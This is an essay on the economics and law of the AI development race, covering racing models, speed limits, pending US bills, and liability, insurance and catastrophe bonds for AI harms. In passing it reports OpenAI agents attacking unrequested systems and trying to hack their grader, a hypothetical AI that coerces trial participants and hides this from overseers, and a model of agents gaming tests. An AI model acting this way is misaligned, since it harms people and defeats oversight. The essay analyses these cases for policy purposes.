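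The prize for speed also explains less of the gap when the full-speed risk is 25%. Its share depends on whether one first removes the prize or makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research. In the main case, making the prize independent of speed first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's level. If each lab first had to count all its hazard, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only 39% of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the prize in the main case and 44% in the 25% case.

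If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ fits, because impatience and the neglect of harm to rivals would already push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk lower than that, at 5 to 10%, though the researchers weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make the risk higher. Even at 5%, the labs would gain a little by slowing down together. A month of delay at racing speed would save 0.31% in hazard, slightly more than the 0.25% at which a common rule would stop adding delay.

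### Why one careful lab is not enough

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A promise by all three to go slowly wouldn't hold, because at that pace each lab would gain by breaking it.

A safety requirement would reduce risk far less on its own than with a common limit on speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, all that remained. The risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also had to follow a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to have little effect on the race, because it covers safety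 controls and audits but not speed.

Adding labs also raises the risk, which conflicts directly with the case for competition. The racing risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab then takes a smaller fraction of the total hazard into account. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as the field grows, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. In Collina and colleagues' simulations, users usually gained a lot from a second provider, so an industry of two or three labs might keep part of that benefit with less danger than an industry of five.

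Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting the industry among more firms raises the danger, but for a different reason. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

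They also identify a critical market size. Firms in markets smaller than this expect to gain from AGI, while firms in larger markets keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

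A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals will cause one with probability 40% if it stays out. Staying out is then worth −40. If the firm joins, the probability rises to 45%, but the firm has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 60 if there is no catastrophe. Joining is worth −45 + 0.55 × 20 = −34, so the firm joins, although it would have been better off if nobody had started. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment timing and calls these conditions the "suicide region". In that region, the gap between the race and the best outcome for society widens as the harm from a catastrophe grows.

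Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that a cap on computing power, a popular form of speed limit, could backfire in an industry with very few labs. In their analysis, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical market size it also makes disaster more likely, but below that size firms use enough of the extra resources for safety to make disaster less likely. The three economists are also more hopeful than Gan about a single firm's restraint. They expect that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's main case, a small step back by one lab has no effect on its rivals, which slow down only if it holds back a lot.

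### When labs can slow down without a rule

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and stick to it, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Real labs can watch one another and react. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

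The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin from that exchange in one of two papers on whether labs could manage without such an agreement. A change to the opening example shows why labs might manage without one. Suppose that if one lab releases early, it also creates a catastrophic risk that lowers each lab's payoff by 10, and that if both release early, the risk lowers each lab's payoff by 12.

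| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 0 | −7 − 10 = −17 |
| Lab releases early | 6 − 10 = −4 | −1 − 12 = −13 |

Each lab now prefers to wait if the other waits, and to release early only if the other does. Their problem is now a lack of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so a larger shared danger can make restraint easier.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate $g$, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that current safety knowledge can handle. *Racing* means always going at top speed. *Pacing* means, roughly, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge improves, although a firm that falls behind may race to catch up.

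Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race together, and safety improves at 40% of top speed. Pacing then means profit growth of 4%, so it costs the firms 6 percentage points of growth a year. It is better for both only if racing carries an average hazard of more than 6% a year. In symbols, the condition is

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is the constant hazard equivalent to the risk of racing forever and $\alpha - \beta$ is the growth rate of profits when both race.

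When that hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, while at high levels pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At levels in between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms in identical circumstances might race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favor pacing. But for some levels of danger, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance.

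Secrecy makes restraint harder. Labs use models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay before a firm can see its rival's new capabilities. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the more it gains by cheating.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) looks at a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profit from a bit more progress exceeds the hazard. In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology, and the two firms also compete for market share. If progress didn't affect market share, both would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. With a moderately strong contest for share, they stop at 0.8. Rivalry makes them accept much more danger, but they still stop eventually, because each sees at once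 when the other stops and then has no reason to continue.

If news that one firm has stopped takes long enough, on average, to reach its rival, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps going, and it still bears the risk that the rival creates. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they go further than they would if each could see immediately when the other stopped.

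Trust matters as well as visibility. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a firm that never stops. If each firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. In this middle range, faster detection can hurt at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see.

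These results seem to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information made races more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives a team a reason to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. Visibility therefore helps most when labs can see what their rivals are doing now and have time to respond.

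### Removing or shrinking the prize

Complete openness would have the same effect as a common rule in Gan's model. If every lab published each discovery about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, speeding up that lab's own arrival and raising the shared hazard in the same proportion. The lab would then weigh the whole danger of going faster against the whole benefit, as someone setting a common rule would, and stop at $V = r$.

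Gan lists several problems that would undermine this in practice. If labs publish late, the discoverer has a head start until publication. If they keep some research private, the race continues there. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, who might use them without publishing anything in return. A lab that hides one important discovery while reading other labs' findings gains more than it would in a secretive industry, so openness needs enforcement as much as a speed limit does.

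Another approach is to make winning the race less valuable rather than limit its speed directly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. The main aim was to share the gains from AI widely, but companies would also have less reason to hurry if they stood to keep less of the profit.

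In the main case of Gan's calculations, the prize is worth three times the amount $B$ that each lab gets anyway. If a clause took two-thirds of the prize from the winning lab, $\pi$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and labs would stop speeding up at 4.5% a month instead of 8.25%. Capability research would fall from 50% to 8.4% of computing power, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%, about as much as under a common rule that could add no more than 12 months.

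The levy has to fall mainly on what the winner gets for winning, so a rate that rises with profits makes sense. Taking the same fraction of everything the labs owned wouldn't change $\pi$ or the race. The levy also has to cover every lab, since a company that signs alone reduces only its own reason to hurry. Even then, it can't remove motives other than money. A founder who wants to be the person who built the first superhuman AI, or who fears what a rival would do with one, will hurry even if the profits go to charity.

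### From the models to legislation

The idea of a common limit reached the center of American politics in the fall of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

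He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This order fits Fudenberg and Koh's results, because labs can't respond to one another's restraint until they can see it. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) the same month also called on labs to negotiate a limit that outsiders could check, but not as a replacement for government action.

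Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's results depend on the same judgment about the value of delay. The evidence for it is still mostly the opinion of people in the field.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. It would also set a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, perhaps by making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this legal speed limit the most novel idea in the essay. Anthropic has adopted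 a 14-day version for itself and has delayed training its next model.

The effect of a wait like this depends on how many generations of models it applies to. If there were four before the end of Gan's takeoff period, waits of 60 to 90 days each would add 8 to 12 months in total. That is near the limit of Gan's milder rule, which lowers the risk to 47%. But the benefit would be smaller if labs used the wait to prepare to go faster afterward. A 14-day wait at one company is the kind of restraint that achieves least in Gan's model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

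Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Control over release | Limit on speed |
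|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Regulator can require limits on capability growth or on what goes into development |

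*Independent verification organizations* are government-approved private bodies that check whether a developer meets a safety standard. Representative Lori Trahan now leads the revised FRONTIER Act, which has a different purpose from the original bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. The original aimed to replace differing state laws with uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

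Approval before release does little about the kind of race Gan describes, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses speed. It would let the regulator require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as computing power, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs is closest to Gan's common rule and probably the easiest to check, since a regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure capability. But the bill would create a common rule only if the regulator set comparable limits for every lab.

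Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would be able to order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In Gan's main case, racing labs get through the entire takeoff period in 18 months.

### Foreign rivals

The most common objection to a limit is that other countries would ignore it. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs may get ahead, leaving the world with both the danger and a less democratic winner. Gan's model includes only domestic labs, so it doesn't cover this case. If anything, it supports the objection, because a country that slows down alone is much like the model's single careful lab, which achieves 27% of the gain from a common rule.

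Amodei shares the concern. He rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to keep American export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. His position makes sense as long as the delay is shorter than the lead. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first, and the export controls are meant to preserve such a lead. But the argument gets weaker as the lead shrinks, and it can't justify the 51-month delay that Gan's full common rule would involve.

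*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leave less chance for safety research to succeed. It also questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Fear that a rival will gain one is a reason to race, but it is equally a reason to seek cooperation or deterrence, which could prevent that outcome at lower risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

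These arguments are strongest if governments have the preferences in the table above, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common assumption that each side will race whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh think their models may apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, the objection is serious when each government doubts that the other would ever stop, or would learn too late that the other hadn't stopped. Inspections and early warning would then help more than another promise. But better inspections won't help if one government believes the danger is small, because it would prefer to race even against a rival it trusted completely.

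### Forgone benefits

A limit also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so any delay might lead to more deaths. Gan's common rule gives this almost no weight. It maximizes the labs' joint profits at the end of the takeoff period, and it leaves out the benefits to customers along the way, which would favor a faster pace, and the harm to people outside the industry, which would favor a slower one. The 69 months are therefore not an estimate of what would be best for society.

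About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of the world's population. If advanced AI could prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, then a one-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe by at least one percentage point would save more lives than it lost. In Gan's main case, a rule that adds a year cuts the risk by 28 points. This calculation is rough. Assuming that AI would end death immediately favors speed, while assuming that every catastrophe would kill everyone favors delay.

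A lower estimate of the danger could easily change the answer. If the full-speed risk were 2% and a year of safety work removed a quarter of it, the delay would reduce the risk by half a percentage point but cause more deaths than it prevented, at least under the extreme assumption about curing death. The answer also depends on who is waiting, because someone with a fatal illness has much more to lose from a year's delay than a healthy person does, and more reason to accept a risk that falls on everyone.

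## The case for making developers pay for the harm they cause

A limit on the pace of AI development slows careful and careless labs alike, and someone has to decide where to set it. Charging developers for the harm they cause would let each lab choose its own pace but make harmful choices less profitable. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in the 1920s that governments should tax an activity according to the damage it does to outsiders, and economists still call such a charge *Pigouvian*.

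In the earlier example, a lab gained 10 by releasing a model before it had finished testing, and it bore only 4 of the 40 in expected harm. Charging it for the other 36 would make it wait. It would also change how much the lab spends on safety. Suppose spending $x$ on precautions lowers the probability of an accident to $p(x)$, and an accident does harm $H$. The best choice for society is the $x$ that minimizes

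$$x + p(x)H$$

A lab that would have to pay $L$ after an accident minimizes $x + p(x)L$ instead. If $L = H$, the two problems are the same. The lab keeps adding precautions until another dollar of spending prevents only a dollar of expected harm, and nobody has to tell it which precautions to take.

### What a tax, a court and an insurer have to know

A government can tax carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Lawsuits would not work, since nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular chimney. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that AI is closer to the opposite case. It is hard to estimate in advance how much danger a lab's decision adds, but a court can often trace harm to the AI system that caused it and the company behind it. This favors *liability*, a legal duty to compensate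 victims afterward.

Under *negligence*, a company pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays however careful it was. The law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. A government can also require companies to carry insurance against either kind of claim.

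| Instrument | What someone has to know | Who has to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on risk | The expected harm from each lab's activity | The government, in advance |
| Negligence | Whether the AI caused the harm, how large it was and which precautions were reasonable | A court, afterward |
| Strict liability | Whether the AI caused the harm and how large it was | A court, afterward |
| Compulsory insurance | The expected cost of the claims that the policy covers | An insurer, in advance (the government sets the minimum coverage and checks that the insurer can pay) |

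Negligence is harder for courts to apply than strict liability, and it lets developers avoid paying for some of the harm they cause. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer law article, victims must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and not building the AI doesn't count as one. Suppose the lab in the example can halve the 40 in expected harm by spending 5. If it does, it owes nothing under negligence for the remaining 20. The lab still bears a tenth of that harm itself, so it gains 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 and releases the model, although society loses 15. Under strict liability, the lab would bear the whole loss of 15, so it would wait.

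Strict liability also gives labs a reason to invent better precautions. Negligence law only requires them to follow established practice, and Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Courts could apply strict liability by treating unpredictable, hard-to-control AI as "abnormally dangerous", like dynamite, or legislators could impose it directly. The draft SAFE AI Act, for instance, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

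### Records that make harm provable

Even under strict liability, a victim has to show what the AI did. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that labs reveal too little about their testing and decisions for outsiders to establish responsibility. They point to aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires developers to document their work throughout a program's life so that authorities can audit it. They want AI standards to require similar records, including how a lab traded risk against other goals and why.

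Such records matter even more under negligence. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, could already help a court decide what a reasonable developer would do, regardless of what most developers do.

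They also think that good records would benefit careful labs. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. But a company that expects to lose in court has a reason not to write things down. Trout cites a study of cybersecurity in which insurers hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. A duty to keep records therefore needs its own penalty that applies even if nobody sues.

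### When the harm exceeds the firm's value

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Liability deters such a firm too little. Suppose a firm worth $800 billion might cause $5 trillion in harm. That amount is high but not absurd, since *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A court could order the firm to pay the full $5 trillion, but its owners can't lose more than $800 billion, so the other 84% of the harm doesn't affect their financial calculation.

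Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1%, and every $5 billion spent on precautions halves it. By the formula above, society does best if the firm spends about $14 billion, which lowers the chance to 0.14%. The firm spends only about $0.7 billion, which leaves the chance at 0.90%. Making the law stricter wouldn't help, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has.

How much this matters depends on the size of the accident. Trout concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion, which he takes as the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, but that many start-ups might go bankrupt. His figures are from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown enormously since then. To his own surprise, he decided that other problems distort the industry more, such as the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. He doubts that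 Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He is probably right about accidents of that size, but no lab could pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when their systems cause smaller harms. Courts can add *punitive damages* to the compensation that victims receive. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant another $20 million so that the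 developer pays for that risk too.

This covers the risk only if such a failure was certain to reach a court. If the chance was one in ten, the developer could expect to pay $200 million for a risk of $2 billion, so the damages would have to be ten times larger. As near misses become rarer, the necessary award grows until the firm can't pay that either. The $800 billion firm has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $50 billion. It can afford damages that cover this only if the chance of a near miss is at least 50/800, or about 6%.

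Weil agrees that his approach works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings. Labs might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore base damages on how much the precautions that could have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A jury would find this difficult to judge, but it would at least know how the system had failed, unlike a regulator setting rules in advance.

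The legal obstacles are also serious. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Courts also have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

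### Insurance, shared liability and bonds

Compulsory insurance makes a lab pay some of the cost of potential harm in advance. Insurers base the premium on the risk, so the lab can pay less by becoming safer. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against claims it would never pay.

But insurers can run out of money too. If the $800 billion firm had to buy $20 billion of additional cover, and its insurer could see every precaution and adjust the premium, the firm would raise its safety spending from about $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, still far below the best level of $14 billion. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because insurers can't pay for losses beyond their means. He hopes that insuring smaller accidents will reduce the larger risks anyway, because stronger containment and better protection against theft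 help with both.

Another proposal, *shared residual liability*, would make all frontier labs jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible lab couldn't cover (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Five firms worth $800 billion each could together pay $4 trillion of the $5 trillion in damages. The firm at fault would still lose no more than its own $800 billion, so its incentive would hardly change. Any improvement would have to come from the other four, which would now have a reason to watch it.

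The history of nuclear power suggests that this reason may not be enough. The *Price-Anderson Act* of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators and requires them to carry insurance. Since a 1975 amendment, every operator has also had to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Yet Trout notes that the operators set up an effective body to police themselves only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

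Supporters of the nuclear comparison disagree about the act's limit on liability. Kierans and colleagues think a cap could persuade AI labs to adopt demanding safety standards voluntarily. Weil opposes a cap for AI, even if one makes sense for reactors. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe but that no set of rules could yet make AI safe, so developers or their private insurers should bear the risk of a catastrophe.

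Investors could also take on some of the risk. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose *catastrophe bonds*, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high yearly return, but they lose the money if a specified disaster occurs. The return a lab pays would depend on an independent rating of its safety. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and estimate that investors would want a yearly return of 10–14%. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350–500 million of cover.

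Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would gain from such a market. Even the larger sum is only a ten-thousandth of $5 trillion, so the bonds would be more useful for putting a public price on each lab's safety than for providing compensation. The disaster would also be hard to define. Court rulings are slow, and a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of a certain amount of resources, may be a poor sign of actual harm.

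*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for risks that no private investor could cover. Developers would have to pay the government fees based on risk estimates from experts, some of whom would work for the developers. A scoring method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum* would give the experts a reason to answer honestly by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The fee would apply to risks that no court or private insurer can deal with, but it is effectively a tax on risk, so someone again has to estimate the danger in advance, and even honest experts can be wrong.

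### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make a firm less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurance improves safety only if insurers' inspections, conditions and prices improve a firm's conduct more than moral hazard worsens it. Reviewing evidence from other industries, Trout finds that insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led to more pollution, while insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced them.

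Insurers have more room to help with accidents that hurt outsiders, since customers already push firms to make products safe. They also try harder when a single policy could cost them a great deal. With small claims they can adjust their prices as data comes in, but one catastrophe could ruin them, so they have to study the risk beforehand. Specialist insurers and *mutuals*, which are owned by the firms they insure, have the best records. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets its premiums partly by what the inspectors find.

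The form of liability also affects how insurers behave. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a firm's conduct with industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. It can also save money by helping clients win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. Strict liability makes both tactics less useful. Insurers do badly with harms that appear decades later, as asbestos poisoning did, and have more difficulty when criminals cause the damage.

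Trout concludes from this that there is a good and a bad way to make insurance compulsory for AI. The bad version would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so very little would change. The good version would require only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The cover would have to come from a financially strong insurer, and developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. He expects that no ordinary insurer would offer this, so governments would have to push the labs to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the labs refused.

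A $2 billion policy would barely change what an $800 billion firm stands to lose. Its value would come from creating an organization with the expertise to inspect labs and the power to deny them the insurance they need to operate. Trout's employer insures AI, but his plan would give much of the business to a mutual insurer or a joint pool.

### What insurers cover so far

Insurers are treating AI much as Trout's analysis predicts, increasingly covering small losses but offering very little cover for catastrophes. Weil reported in July 2026 that underwriters at Lloyd's of London were backing policies against chatbot errors, and that cyber insurers had extended their cover to deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Some AI companies have begun to buy cover for AI agents.

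Meanwhile, insurers have been excluding AI from general policies. Many older policies don't mention AI, and brokers told Trout that these would probably pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. As losses rose in 2025, more insurers added exclusions. By November, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Exclusions can be a step toward separately priced AI cover, but a company may have no cover for AI losses until it buys a separate policy.

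Catastrophes are mostly uninsured because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might sell AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical cyber insurance rates. He expects few offers above $500 million.

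A shared model also makes losses harder to spread, because its failure can hit many industries at once, as Tomei and colleagues point out. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies for $10 million each, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $200 million. If all the clients rely on the same model, which fails in one year out of a hundred, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year it fails.

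### Losses that investors leave out

Firms already pay for some of the harm from misaligned AI without any lawsuit, because an AI that ignores its instructions is bad for business. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, works out how far this protects society. Each firm in the model gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount $a$ into useful work and diverts the rest, $b$, to something that nobody authorized, such as passing a performance test without doing the work it was supposed to measure. The agent maximizes

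$$m(X)\,\Pi(a) + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the firm's profit and the second term is the agent's score on the unauthorized task. The weight $\psi$ is how much the agent values that score, and $b_0$ controls how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal. $X$ is the total diversion by all firms' agents. It raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, and $m(X)$ is the share of profits that firms can expect to keep.

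Markets restrain diversion in this model. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agent values profit as well as its score, it has less reason to divert more. But the shared danger encourages diversion, since a disaster would reduce profits without affecting the score. With one set of numbers, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

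When a firm decides how much AI capacity to install, it considers the output it will lose to its own agent's diversion and its own exposure to a disaster. But it ignores three effects that appear when every firm expands. First, more diversion makes a disaster more likely for everyone. Second, the higher risk makes useful work less rewarding for every agent, which causes further diversion. Third, expansion pushes up wages, which makes useful AI less profitable and diversion more attractive.

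Firms therefore install too much AI, as long as each unit of diversion causes no more than one further unit through the feedback from shared risk. In Pinter's example, a little more capacity is worth 0.200 to the investor, exactly what it costs, but only 0.141 to society. The best amount of capacity is about 14% below the market level. Liability could make a firm pay for its own contribution to a disaster, but courts are unlikely to award damages for an expansion that raised wages and changed how other firms' agents behaved. This is an argument for a modest limit on investment even where liability works well.

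The argument depends on where the investment goes. Pinter also considers an economy with a software industry and a device industry. More AI in the device industry can make software relatively scarce and raise its price, which draws the software agents back to useful work, so total diversion may fall. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other. A uniform tax on computing power is therefore a crude substitute for a charge on harm.

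If every firm spends more on checking what agents do, wages rise and cancel part of the benefit, but moving money from new capacity to checking can raise welfare. Pinter has no measurements of how much real agents divert, so he asked leading language models for plausible values. Their central estimates imply little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk for now. Pinter's model therefore explains why markets might build too much AI, but it is not evidence that they have already built far too much.

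### Causation, delay and innovation

In 2024 Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry, among other things, that liability can't reach every harm. Weil agrees that political disinformation and election interference are largely beyond it. A post on the Institute for Law & AI's site explains that the effects of a race between developers are largely beyond it too. If Meta published a model, Chinese labs learned from it, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and OpenAI's next system hurt someone, no court would hold Meta responsible.

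Liability would therefore slow a race but not end it. In Gan's main case, making each lab account for all the hazard from its own research reduced the risk only about three-fifths as much as a common rule did. A judgment from an American court may also be worthless against a foreign lab.

Critics also say that courts are too slow. A lawsuit can take years, and the racing labs in Gan's scenario get through the whole dangerous period in 18 months. Weil replies that companies change their behavior when they expect to pay, and a legislature can create that expectation before the first accident. Compulsory insurance would make the cost immediate and would help with founders who underestimate the danger, since they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer. This is a good answer for accidents that insurers will cover, but for larger ones it relies on labs believing that courts would award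 enormous damages under untested rules.

The concern about innovation is stronger than it first appears, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their products. Suppose a model would earn its developer 10, bring other people benefits worth 25 and cause expected harm of 15. Society would gain 20, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 5 and cancel the release. Weil would subsidize the benefits to other people directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Not charging the developer for the harm would also make the release profitable, but it would remove the developer's reason to reduce that harm. Subsidies are better in principle, but they require the government to estimate how much other people benefit.

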